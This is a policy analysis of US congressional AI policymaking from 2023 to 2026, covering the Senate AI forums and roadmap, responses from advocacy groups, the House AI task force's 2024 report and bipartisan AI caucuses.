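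Others at the forums wanted related duties. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United, a union, wanted to require employers to show that AI used in health care was safe and equitable. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was concerned that some products, such as software that analyses videos of job candidates, do not work for anyone. In his written statement, he suggested "minimum performance requirements for particularly consequential decisions".

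Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagreed with Hewitt about the need for new law. She argued that voter intimidation is something a person does with a tool, and that existing laws still apply when the tool is AI. The activists' case partly supports her, because they lost in court under the Voting Rights Act. But Hewitt did not think that law was enough to deal with AI, and he said that people who saw no need for regulation were denying "the everyday reality of Black voters". Miller noted that no federal law covered an AI-amplified version of the scheme.

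After the second forum, whose guests included the head of the NAACP, Schumer listed "job loss, racial and gender bias, economic displacement" among the harms that the country should minimise through what he called sustainable innovation. On the Senate floor he added that only the government could provide the guardrails for this. At that point he had not said who would have to test for discrimination.

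In the roadmap, the hosts acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", a legal term for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. They encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They were more direct about biological weapons, saying themselves that AI could increase the risk instead of attributing the concern to others.

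The roadmap also said existing civil rights law needed to apply effectively to AI, which is closer to Huddleston's position than to Hewitt's. It allowed for testing requirements on high-risk uses, but only "if necessary" and case by case. It was firmest about finance, where it encouraged committees to develop legislation to ensure that companies use "accurate and representative data" in their AI models. This could reduce bias in lending, a problem that one guest at the fourth forum had too little time to discuss.

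The finance passage also shows how easily the wrong people can be credited. In the same bullet point, the hosts supported a review of gaps in financial regulation from the bill S. 3050. Miller's tracker shows that the bill was their own. They had introduced it around the time of the second forum, at least a week before the forum on lending. Anyone who compared only the guests' statements with the roadmap could conclude that the guests had put the review on the agenda.

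### Why influence is hard to prove

The same difficulty applies to the $32 billion. The roadmap repeats SCSP's main request, but the hosts had known about the figure for years. Bajraktari's statement thanked all four hosts because they had "led the charge in the Senate" to act on the commission's strategy. All four had also spoken at an SCSP summit the month before. Schumer announced agreement on the sum when the forum was half over. He repeated it in his closing remarks, which his office published as a prepared text, so his staff may have written the number into them before the guests had finished speaking.

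SCSP's seats at the forums probably did little to persuade the hosts, although they gave Schumer a good occasion to promote a number he already liked. Schmidt and Bajraktari had most of their influence earlier, through the commission, which Schumer credited in his remarks on the second forum without mentioning SCSP. A senator can adopt an official commission's figure more easily than a think tank's, because doing so does not look like a favour to one group. Few other policy groups have leaders who once ran a national commission, so SCSP's success would be hard to copy.

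Some requests were also easier to grant than others because the hosts, two Democrats and two Republicans, wanted recommendations all four could sign. An objection from even one host was presumably enough to weaken or remove a passage. Research funding helps universities, companies and government agencies, and all taxpayers share its cost. A duty to test AI systems costs particular companies money, and many of those companies had people at the forums who could object.

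If this explanation is right, groups that failed to get rules should have done better when they asked for money, and there are signs that they did. Bourgon wanted a licensing office and funding for evaluations, and the hosts supported money for testing and for the AI Safety Institute. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University hoped for more research on responsible AI, and the hosts included transparency, explainability and privacy among their research priorities. SCSP asked for institutions instead of funds and did worse. These cases suggest that the kind of request mattered at least as much as who made it, but there are only a few of them, and the hosts might have funded such research anyway.

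People can also influence a roadmap by keeping a proposal out of it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz opposed licensing at the eighth forum, and the hosts did not recommend it. He may have helped to convince them, or they may never have considered it seriously. Comparing texts cannot show which happened, so it will tend to miss the influence of anyone who wanted Congress to do nothing.

Early drafts of the roadmap, staff notes or a record of what each host believed in summer 2023 would be better evidence. An unusual phrase that appeared in only one guest's statement would also help. The proposal to treat some AI systems like nuclear weapons secrets is distinctive enough to have come from a single person, but the hosts did not name a guest as the source of that or any other recommendation.

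### What the Future of Life Institute did next

After the last forums, Mike Rounds told reporters, "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in". Schumer defended the roadmap in similar terms the following May. According to Lawfare, he said that it was meant to inform committees and that he had never intended it to produce legislation itself. By that account, policy groups still had a chance to influence the bills.

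Tegmark's group, the Future of Life Institute, published *Turning Vision into Action*, a paper on how to implement the roadmap, on 17 June 2024. The institute's policy team praised the hosts for "a remarkable grasp of the critical questions" but thought the roadmap lacked urgency. They worried that the November election would change Congress's priorities and members before committees had finished their work. They went through the roadmap subject by subject, often quoting it, and proposed requirements in place of the hosts' suggestions.

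| Subject | The hosts' request to committees | The institute's version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Develop a framework for when to require it | Independent audits of advanced systems, by auditors who can block a release |
| Proxies for capability | Explore them where direct tests fall short | Several thresholds, any one of which makes an audit and a licence compulsory |
| Liability | Consider whether new standards are needed | Strict liability for the most advanced systems, so that a victim need not prove carelessness |
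| Centre for sharing warnings about AI | Explore whether there is a need for one | Create it and require developers to give it documentation |
| Security mechanisms on chips | Investigate whether they are feasible | Require them on chips that train advanced AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Assess whether to write Pentagon policy into law | Write it into law and require "meaningful human control" |

The institute suggested, as examples, thresholds of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. A high score on a test of capabilities or risks could also bring a model under the rules. With a single threshold, a developer could avoid the rules by making a smaller but equally capable model. Several thresholds would make that harder, but they would also require audits of some large models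 that pose little danger.

The institute wanted a central authority to apply these rules, because a general-purpose system might be used in schools, hospitals, banks and the armed forces at the same time. It suggested starting the authority inside the Department of Energy or Commerce to avoid the delay of building an agency from nothing. Its precedent was the government's cybersecurity agency, which began as a directorate within the Department of Homeland Security.

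The institute also asked for some of the spending that the hosts had already endorsed to go to safety. It wanted Congress to use the national research resource to pay for secure testing facilities, and to set aside part of the funding for AI in critical infrastructure to study safety and security. These were probably among its more realistic requests, because they would change how the government spent money without regulating companies.

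Working from the roadmap let the institute show a committee aide a sentence that four senators had signed and then offer a law to match it. But the institute also had to treat a document without binding rules as a significant achievement, which may have made it easier for the hosts to claim support from people worried about extreme risk. The institute kept its demands, including licensing, which the hosts had left out.

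### The shadow report

Other groups had already rejected the roadmap as a starting point. On 20 May 2024, five days after the roadmap's release, they published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a shadow report. Thirteen organisations contributed, including Friends of the Earth, the AI Now Institute, Color of Change and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Another contributor, the privacy group EPIC (2024), counted 53 organisations and individual advocates in all that backed the report.

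EPIC described the report as a "complement and counterpoint" to the roadmap, but the text is more hostile. The coalition called it "futile to engage with the product of a process" that had favoured corporate interests. It set out its own agenda under 11 headings, with links to 206 studies, articles and other resources, rather than answering the hosts' recommendations. It argued that, before the first forum met, Congress already had enough evidence to legislate.

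The headings cover racial justice, immigration, accountability, labour, privacy, competition, consumers, democracy, industrial policy, poverty and climate change. Some of the coalition's demands are specific, such as a law to limit how much personal data companies collect, and a suspension of AI in policing and immigration enforcement until it meets essential safeguards. Others are much broader, such as breaking up technology monopolies and giving workers decision-making power over AI. None of the headings is about catastrophic risk, the institute's main concern, but both documents call for independent checks on AI systems and for public money to serve the public.

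The coalition also pointed to industry money to explain the hosts' conclusions. It wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in the previous year, and cited a report by two campaign groups that Schumer had taken more than $780,000 in contributions from the technology sector. These sums show that companies had ways to reach senators outside the forums. They are weak evidence that industry money shaped any particular sentence in the roadmap, because the companies lobby on many subjects and contributions to Schumer do not explain why two Republicans signed it.

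Some of the coalition's complaints about the text go too far. It wrote that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion, when the hosts could only encourage other senators to provide the money. It also claimed that the hosts had left out AI's effect on the environment entirely. They had asked for surveys of data centres' energy use and for efforts to limit the rising demand, although they were more concerned with competition and prices than with the climate.

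The groups shared the report first with Axios, which covered it in *Shadow AI report released* (2024). Staying outside the process also let them raise subjects that the hosts had ignored, such as the surveillance of immigrants, and criticise Schumer's donors without worrying about their next invitation. They kept their demands intact, whereas the forums had turned similar ones into matters for committees to explore.

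But the coalition gave committees less to work with. By refusing to engage with the roadmap, it passed up several sentences that supported its position. A civil rights group could have used the hosts' passages on opaque AI systems and on representative data in finance, as the Future of Life Institute used the one on testing. Accusing Schumer of stalling regulation was also unlikely to win his support, which mattered because he scheduled Senate votes.

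Having a seat at the forums did not determine which approach a group took. Rashad Robinson, the president of Color of Change, was a guest at the forum on privacy and liability, but his organisation contributed to the shadow report. He said in a statement to Roll Call that "Schumer is not taking AI seriously". The Center for AI Policy worked on catastrophic risk, as the institute did, but had no seat and dismissed the roadmap within a day.

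Public Knowledge, whose president had attended the same forum as Robinson, supported both the roadmap and the shadow report. It called the roadmap "an important step forward" on bipartisan consensus and said the shadow report challenged Congress to answer questions that the hosts had left open. It endorsed many of the coalition's goals but did not join its attack on the process, so it was free to quote the hosts to a committee and to use the coalition's evidence to argue for going further.

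## The House task force and its report of December 2024

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, launched the House task force on AI in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Its work was starting that spring as the four Senate hosts finished their roadmap. The task force published its report on 17 December. The report covers far more ground than the roadmap and is more direct about discrimination, but none of its 15 chapters is mainly about catastrophic risk.

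### How the task force gathered evidence

In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), Johnson said that he and Jeffries had set up the task force because AI could rapidly transform the economy and national security, and they wanted the United States to keep its lead. Don Beyer, a Democratic member who later helped found the AI safety caucus, spoke of guardrails against "current and emerging threats", according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). He called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties".

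The members spent almost a year consulting "business leaders, government officials, technical experts, academics, and legal scholars", according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). The task force also heard from some advocacy groups, which that list omits. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights named herself and three members of an advisory council at her organisation among those it heard from: Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler. Wiley, Hewitt and Ballantyne had been guests at the Senate forums, so at least on civil rights, both chambers drew on some of the same people.

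Individual members also asked for advice on their own subjects. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, sent healthcare organisations a request for information. Such requests suit specialised groups, which can reply in detail about their own field without competing with chief executives for a few minutes of speaking time.

The table compares the two processes.

| | Senate forums and roadmap | House task force and report |
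|---|---|---|
| Members in charge | Four senators, two from each party | 24 representatives, twelve from each party |
| Record of participation | A guest list for each of the nine forums | An appendix on the task force's events |
| Written evidence | Statements from almost every guest at the last eight forums | No appendix of experts' statements |
| Who settled the text | The four hosts | The task force, in consultation with committees of jurisdiction |
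| Result | 31 pages, mostly requests to committees | 273 pages of explanation, findings and recommendations |

The Senate process left a better record of what each guest wanted. It is much harder to trace a sentence in the House report to the group that suggested it. Wiley said the report's contents were "better for" civil society's advice, and thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure the task force considered civil rights. Her account is plausible, since civil rights has its own chapter, but the two Democrats might have insisted on that chapter without the advice.

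The House process gave advisers closer contact with the people who vote on bills. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called the report the "consensus-driven final work product" of all 24 members. The members came from the key committees, which the task force also consulted, so a group that persuaded one of them might influence the report and also gain an ally at a committee markup.

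The report is also more useful than the roadmap to a member of Congress who missed the meetings. The task force explained each subject before making recommendations and added appendices on how AI works, existing government policies and the difficulty of defining AI.

### Seven principles

The task force's report set out 66 findings and 89 recommendations, figures that Iyer and Hendrix took from the document itself. Kudrin and colleagues counted 85 recommendations and gave the report's length as 273 pages, while Iyer and Hendrix gave it as 253. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) gave only a combined figure of "more than 150 findings and recommendations".

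Seven principles run through the report:

- Work out whether an issue is new to AI.
- Promote innovation.
- Protect people against AI's risks and harms.
- Equip the government to use AI.
- Leave regulation to the agencies that oversee each sector.
- Move in small steps.
- Keep people at the centre of AI policy.

The principle about novelty determines when Congress needs a new law. A lender that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. The task force wrote that some other risks are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". In those cases, Congress needs to look harder at whether existing rules are enough.

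### Regulating one sector at a time

Under the sectoral approach, agencies that already regulate a field would also regulate AI in it. Bank regulators would supervise lending software, for example, and health regulators would supervise software that reads scans. The main alternative is a single law or agency covering AI in all fields.

Supporters of the sectoral approach argue that the same kind of software poses different dangers in different fields. An error in a program that advises farmers may ruin part of a crop, while an error in a diagnosis may kill a patient. An agency that knows the field can tell which errors matter and often has the legal power to act on them. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF said the approach would make oversight "both practical and precise".

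The argument for small steps is that AI changes quickly. If Congress passes a narrow law and gets it wrong, the damage is limited and a later Congress can correct it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, thought this approach suited a general-purpose technology that was still evolving fast.

The approach depends on agencies, and the task force acknowledged that they need more money and expertise to oversee AI in their fields. It recommended new ways of hiring specialists. It also noted that 80 per cent of federal spending on information technology goes on maintaining outdated systems.

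Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected that the approach was "ex-post", meaning that regulators act after a harm has appeared. She wanted Congress to require transparency and basic protections while developers were still building a product. She argued that Congress had waited with social media more than twenty years earlier and that the harms were now plain. She also thought that letting each agency set its own rules would produce inconsistencies.

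Her objection is stronger for general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute had argued six months earlier when it asked for a central authority. Each sector's regulator can check one use of such a model, and can handle a problem like a biased loan decision well, but none is clearly responsible for the model before anyone uses it, even if the model itself is dangerous.

Seven of the chapters deal with particular parts of the economy or the government. The table draws on Kudrin and colleagues' summary of them.

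| Chapter | Benefits the task force expected | Problems it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Government use | More modern computer systems; better defence against cyberattacks | No single source of guidance; too few experts |
| Education and workforce | New jobs; AI that helps most workers and does not replace them | An estimated 40 per cent of workers will need new skills within three years |
| Energy and data centres | Better-run power grids; help with nuclear power and new energy sources | High demand for electricity and water; carbon emissions |
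| Small business | Tools that owners are eager to use | Limited knowledge; start-up and compliance costs |
| Agriculture | More efficient farms; earlier warning of wildfires | High costs; poor internet connections |
| Healthcare | Less paperwork; faster drug development; better diagnosis | Inconsistent data standards; systems that cannot exchange records |
| Financial services | Fraud detection; services for people whom banks neglect | Bias; weak data security; risks to the wider financial system |

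Many of the problems in the right-hand column, such as cost, poor data and lack of skill, slow down the use of AI. The table therefore gives some support to the complaint by Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute that the report was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration", even in fields where the benefits of large AI systems were unproven. Her claim that it only gestured at harms was less fair, because the task force examined several of them at length in the remaining chapters, though it often did not propose a rule.

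### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The task force described several ways Congress could do this with AI. It could impose the same rules everywhere, forbid states to act for a certain period, set a floor that states may exceed, or set a ceiling that they may not.

The members chose none of these and instead recommended that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that apply to AI in different sectors. They recognised that states can tailor laws to local needs and try out ideas before the country adopts them. But in the chapter on privacy, they warned that a confusing "patchwork" of state laws burdens small businesses most.

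Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the task force "completely punts" on the most important question, how Congress should deal with state AI laws. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, Connecticut had almost passed one, and Texas legislators were discussing another. Thierer expected more in 2025 and thought they could make the report's good recommendations irrelevant. Chilson also wanted Congress to cut through what he called a "growing thicket" of state laws. Castro was happier because he read the chapter as support for a single national framework.

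Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drew the opposite conclusion from the same pages. He wanted federal law to be a floor, and said that states had long been the first to set guardrails for new technology. Fazlullah agreed that Congress should set minimum protections and support states that wanted to do more.

People disagreed about pre-emption partly because they disagreed about whether states were mostly testing useful rules or mostly adding costs. A study could help to answer that by comparing what companies spend on compliance with the harms that state laws prevent. But waiting for a study favoured opponents of pre-emption, because states could go on passing laws while the researchers worked. The task force deferred the question, which became one of the main fights over AI in the next Congress.

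### Open models

The task force took a clearer position on open AI models. It focused mainly on models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and, in most cases, modify it.

The members found that publishing weights helps research and innovation, and that small companies in particular can save money by building on an open model. They also warned that criminals could misuse a model, adversaries could use it to speed up their own AI work, and people could produce more of certain harmful material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They did not conclude that the government should restrict open models, but they left room for restrictions later.

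The House members went further than the Senate hosts, who had only asked committees to investigate how the choice between open and closed models affects policy. The ACLU and Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress both approved of the House members' preference for judging the risks on evidence. The ACLU's support shows that the argument over open models is not simply between business and civil society.

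Waiting for evidence before regulating open-weight models is risky because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. If a later test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, a new rule will stop only the next release. At the eighth Senate forum, Stuart Russell had proposed building a remote shutdown into every copy. The more common answer is to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, so the task force's position on testing is important.

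### Standards and testing

The task force recommended research on evaluating AI systems and common standards for doing so. It wanted the United States to keep leading work on international standards, and it supported partnerships between government and industry and faster transfer of university research to the market. The government had spent $2.9 billion on AI research and development in 2023, and the members wanted this support to continue. The Senate hosts had asked for $32 billion a year, but Kudrin and colleagues report no comparable target in the House chapter.

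Chilson liked the emphasis on industry-led testing methods that technical experts would develop from the bottom up. He said many existing evaluations relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. He had a point, since a legal duty to pass a poor test could give the public false confidence.

The House members wrote much more about standards than the senators did, but were more cautious about compulsory testing. In their roadmap, the senators had asked committees for a framework to decide when the government should require evaluation before release. Several readers found nothing as strong in the House report. Fazlullah criticised its lack of "safety-by-design", meaning protection that developers build in from the start. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted companies to assess the effects of their algorithms before deploying them. Wiley regretted the absence of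 "regular testing, assessments, and a prohibition on biased AI".

### Autonomous weapons

In the chapter on national security, the members treated AI as both a way to protect the country and a threat to it. They warned that adversaries were already adopting AI for military use. They wrote that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal articles and citations. They also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party's lower standards for using AI as a weapon raised "grave concerns". They wanted the US armed forces to be able to use AI anywhere in the world, including places where an enemy tries to keep them out.

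The task force also called for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, The Washington Times (2024) reported. It urged the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead by holding hearings, and to bear in mind that not all members are experts on AI. The newspaper read this as a call for Congress to be more aggressive.

Hearings can expose a bad policy, but the Pentagon can keep it unless Congress changes the law. The Senate hosts had asked committees to assess whether to write the existing policy into law, which would stop a future administration from weakening it without Congress. The House approach has the advantage of naming a committee, whereas the Senate roadmap mostly referred to "the relevant committees" without specifying which. The Armed Services Committee also works on the yearly defence bill, so its members could act on what they learned from hearings.

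Brennan pointed out that this bill had passed both chambers in the same week with provisions to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. She warned against diverting attention from defence, energy and workplaces, where the rapid adoption of AI faces few legal obstacles.

### Discrimination and copyright

The House members stated directly that AI can introduce bias and harm people's civil rights, whereas the senators had attributed concerns about AI's unequal effects to other people. The House members explained that the data may be skewed or incomplete, or may leave some groups out. Venzke noted that they also recognised design flaws and users' mistakes as causes, and discussed the dangers of facial recognition in policing.

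In five recommendations, the members called for people to stay involved in significant decisions, agencies to understand and guard against discrimination, regulators to get the means to do so, users to learn when and how AI affects them, and technical standards that reduce bias. They did not propose the compulsory testing that Hewitt had asked the senators for in 2023.

The task force was more hesitant about copyright. Authors, artists and news organisations had sued AI companies for training models on their work, and the members decided not to recommend legislation while so many cases were before the courts. They did want Congress to clarify how existing law applies to AI, and to protect people against deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice.

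Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, part of the Open Markets Institute, called this chapter a "giant letdown". The members had noted that companies spend money collecting and cleaning training data, but not that news organisations spend money gathering the news. They had also repeated the companies' argument that protecting copyright at such a scale would be very hard. Radsch replied that counting the calories in food was hard too, and the government still requires food producers to do it. The comparison works better for disclosure than for payment, since a food label lists the ingredients but does not settle who owns them.

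She was also surprised to find competition policy in an appendix, among subjects for future study. A few companies control most of the chips, computing power, data and talent, and she thought this concentration threatened innovation and national security. Her colleague Claire Kelloway made the same complaint about the chapter on agriculture. Large agribusinesses hold the data that farm software needs and profit if the software recommends their own products.

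### Where catastrophic risk appears

The Senate hosts devoted one of their eight sections to AI risks and raised AGI and biological weapons in another. The House task force gave energy, small business and agriculture a chapter each, but had no chapter on catastrophic risk. That subject fits best in the chapters on national security, on open models, and on research and standards.

Kudrin and colleagues summarised every chapter of the report. The dangers they describe that come closest to catastrophe are misuse of open models by malicious actors and military AI in the hands of hostile states. They mention no discussion of AGI, extinction, loss of control, or biological and chemical weapons. The task force may still have discussed these subjects, since an article of that length can easily omit a few paragraphs of a 273-page report, but the omission suggests that none of them was prominent.

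Reactions from two readers with opposite views suggest that the report did not focus on catastrophic risk. Chilson praised the task force for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risk, was also pleased, but he cited only general points, including support for standards, evaluations and research, and the task force's view that "a thoughtful, risk-based approach" can promote innovation. He did not mention a recommendation on AGI or bioweapons, though he would have had good reason to if the report had made one.

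Chilson may have stretched the idea of demonstrable harm a little, but was right that it went beyond one chapter of the report. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force asked policymakers to focus on demonstrable harms in its chapter on synthetic media, where it worried that public alarm about fake images would lead to limits on free speech. Venzke found the same reasoning in the passages on generative AI and open models.

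Applied strictly, such a standard would prevent Congress from acting against any disaster that had not yet happened. But if a controlled experiment counts as a demonstration, a trial in which a model helped people plan a biological attack could justify a rule before a real attack took place. The people at the Senate forum who feared catastrophe could accept that reading, and so perhaps could some of the sceptics, who had complained about a lack of data.

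The principle about novelty is more helpful to safety groups. A model that escapes its developer's control, or gives a novice the skills of a weapons scientist, would clearly be a risk that comes from new capabilities. The passage Green-Lowe quoted contains no proposal about catastrophe, but his group could show it to a committee and argue that existing regulators had no rules for such a model.

### Why the House wrote less about it

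The need for consensus can explain only part of the difference from the roadmap. Twenty-four members had to agree on the House report, compared with four on the roadmap, and opinions on catastrophic risk varied widely. That can explain why the report made no strong proposal on the subject, but it doesn't explain why the report has no chapter on it. The members also disagreed about pre-emption and had no settled view on copyright, yet they gave each a full chapter that ends without a firm answer. They could have treated catastrophic risk in the same way.

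The membership explains more. Johnson and Jeffries picked people to represent the committees of jurisdiction, so the report naturally followed those committees' subjects. There are committees for agriculture, small business and financial services, but none for catastrophic AI risk. The sectoral principle had a similar effect, since it starts from where people use AI rather than from what the most capable systems can do. Lack of interest among the members is a weaker explanation, since Beyer helped start a caucus on AI safety two years later and had spoken of emerging threats at the outset.

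The election may also have affected the text. The report came out six weeks after Republicans won the White House and both chambers. The party's platform promised to repeal President Biden's main executive order on AI, and Vice President-elect JD Vance had warned that too much regulation would reduce competition. President-elect Trump had picked David Sacks, an advocate of lighter regulation, to lead on AI. Members who wanted the new Congress to use their work had a reason to avoid sounding alarmist.

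Several facts count against giving the election too much weight, though. Most of the consultations took place before it, and the Speaker who set up the task force was already a Republican. The members also kept a chapter on civil rights and asked for human involvement in important decisions, neither of which fits easily with a hands-off approach. Only earlier drafts could show whether anyone removed passages on catastrophe after November. Without those drafts, the task force's membership and its sector-by-sector method are the better explanation, because they account for both what the report includes and what it omits.

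### How policy groups responded

Business groups were pleased with the report. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw said that the findings closely matched the Chamber's call for "a sector-specific, risk-based approach" and welcomed the attention to small businesses. The Chamber had also praised the Senate roadmap for agreeing with its earlier requests.

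Castro praised the report more than most, calling it "a clear and actionable vision". He said it set out exactly what to regulate, who should do it and how. That fairly describes the general approach, but not the sections on pre-emption and copyright, where the members recommended studying pre-emption and being patient on copyright. Thierer, who shared much of Castro's outlook, thought the report offered good principles but left many key questions unanswered.

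The bigger change since May was among civil rights groups and other critics of the Senate roadmap. The fifteen reactions to the House report that Iyer and Hendrix collected are far more favourable than the statements on the roadmap were. The table shows how five organisations or people responded to both documents.

| Organisation or person | On the Senate roadmap | On the House report |
|---|---|---|
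| ACLU | Too little on discrimination; few safeguards for military AI | An "important step", but the country needs more concrete action |
| Leadership Conference | A "first small step" that focused on investment | A balanced report, with "notable gaps" on testing and election disinformation |
| Alondra Nelson | "Too flimsy to protect our values" | Encouraging on privacy, workers and bias |
| AI Now Institute | The product of a "stalling tactic" | Names real harms but offers few useful remedies |
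| Center for AI Policy | A roadmap with "no destination" | A "landmark" report and a "critical step forward" |

Part of the reason is that the House members plainly acknowledged discrimination and gave it a chapter, which the ACLU and Nelson both said they valued. Participation may also have mattered, since Wiley and Hewitt had given advice for the report. But they had also been guests at the Senate forums, and Wiley had been much less enthusiastic about the roadmap, so being consulted was not enough to win her praise.

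Expectations had also fallen. In May, civil rights advocates could still compare Congress unfavourably with a White House that was writing rules on AI, but by December that administration had a month left in office. Nelson wrote that the members deserved credit for good faith "at a time when tech CEOs are starting to call the shots in Washington". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology used the report to remind the incoming administration that Congress had repeatedly required the government to use AI responsibly.

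The Center for AI Policy's change of tone is the hardest response to explain from the report's content. Green-Lowe had criticised the Senate hosts for producing no draft legislation. The House task force produced none either, and it wrote less than they had about the extreme risks that his group was set up to reduce. He may have valued the task force's support for evaluations, or wanted good relations with members who would still be in Congress in January. A small group like his has more to lose than the ACLU does from offending the few representatives who follow its subject.

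Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS wrote that the real "x-risk" (existential risk) was the lack of data privacy, because it allows others to manipulate public opinion and track people by their faces. She also wrote that AI systems may develop arbitrary preferences that do not match any historical form of prejudice, so a test that looks only for known kinds of discrimination could miss them.

The report helped many of these groups mainly by supporting a bill they already wanted. Hewitt said the AI Civil Rights Act "must immediately follow", now that both chambers had studied the problem. Venzke asked Congress to pass the same kind of legislation, and Hewitt's colleague Alex Ault warned members against signing "blank checks" for AI development in the meantime. A finding by twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats that AI can discriminate helps such a campaign because opponents cannot easily dismiss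 it as one party's opinion.

However, the groups had to take that finding to other people, because the task force's work ended when it delivered the report. In February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues were unsure whether the report would shape what Congress did under the new administration. The clearest early match was an executive order that President Biden issued on 14 January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It covered building data centres and supplying them with clean energy, and addressed many of the concerns in the report. The task force probably had little to do with the order, since Biden was reportedly considering one in the same week that the report came out.

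## Bipartisan AI caucuses as standing venues

A caucus can continue for as long as its members want it, unlike a task force, which ends with its report, so a policy group has time to build a relationship with the same offices over several years. Congress has three bipartisan caucuses that deal mainly with AI. The House and Senate each have an older one, and the House caucus on AI safety began on 19 November 2026.

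### What a caucus can do for a policy group

Outside groups can reach a caucus most easily through an aide. The House register of caucuses names each one's chairs and the aides who handle it. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (February 2026) lists four chairs and four aides for the older AI caucus. One of those aides also handles a caucus on advanced air mobility, a field that includes air taxis. Even a well-supported caucus therefore gets only part of a few people's working week, and an outside expert who can explain a technical subject quickly saves them time.

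Experts can also speak to a caucus. The House Ethics Committee's manual gives the example of an academic who addresses an informal caucus on foreign trade. But a caucus and an outside group may not sponsor an event together, so a think tank that wants to hold a conference with a caucus has to be the sole host. The committee says members can then speak, serve as honorary chairs or sign invitations on the think tank's stationery, as long as guests can tell who the host is.

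A briefing is worth more if it leads to a bill. A member who likes an idea can introduce it as a bill, and colleagues from the caucus can co-sponsor it. The caucus can also endorse the bill. An endorsement does not commit caucus members to vote for it, but shows a committee chair that members of both parties want it.

Informal groups once had far more resources than today's caucuses, as Eckman explains. The Democratic Study Group, which liberal and moderate House Democrats formed in 1959, had an office and paid staff who wrote analyses of coming bills. In a 1977 House survey, 37 per cent of members and 66 per cent of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on its material for bills due on the floor. The House abolished such organisations in 1995 and replaced them with the present kind of caucus.

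Since 2015, the House has let some caucuses have assigned staff, but only 11 of the 408 registered in 2021–22 had this status. Under the rules the House adopted in 2023, a caucus could qualify only if it had been registered in the previous Congress and shared staff with at least 30 members' offices. The AI safety caucus started with 29 members, one fewer than the number of offices required.

### The House AI caucus

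John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in May 2017. In *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, Delaney's office said the caucus would inform policymakers about the effects of AI and help ensure that innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible". The caucus still used nearly the same words on its website in 2026.

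The caucus, the first on AI in Congress, initially had no clear legislative agenda, which was unusual, according to Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017). Its founders mainly wanted to show colleagues that AI was not evil and could be useful. That July, Elon Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and WGBH's *Lawmakers* (2017) described the caucus as a counter to such warnings. Such fears later led members to found the newest AI caucus.

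Industry was involved from the start. David Kenny, who ran IBM's AI product Watson, attended the first briefing. The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reported that the caucus was working with industry groups, and that Delaney appeared before reporters with Kenny and the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body. The council was later represented at one of the Senate forums. In 2018 The Washington Times mocked the caucus's talk of the public good, saying that AI was also good for lawmakers looking for a lucrative investment.

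Researchers and non-profits also spoke to the AI Caucus. In 2018 it used Twitter to thank three discussion speakers, including Osonde Osoba, then a researcher at RAND, and Byron Auguste, who runs Opportunity@Work, a non-profit concerned with jobs. The co-chairs also used the feed to ask Facebook how it planned to use AI and what it was doing about bias and privacy. Facebook did not have to answer, because a caucus, unlike a committee, cannot issue a subpoena.

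The caucus's motto was "Educate then Legislate", according to *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, a statement from Olson's office, but legislation came slowly. In December 2017 Delaney and Olson backed a bill to study AI's effects and promote its development, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey also supported (*Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill*). The bill did not become law, but two of its Senate supporters held influential positions by the time of the forums. Cantwell was chairing the commerce committee, and Young was one of the four hosts.

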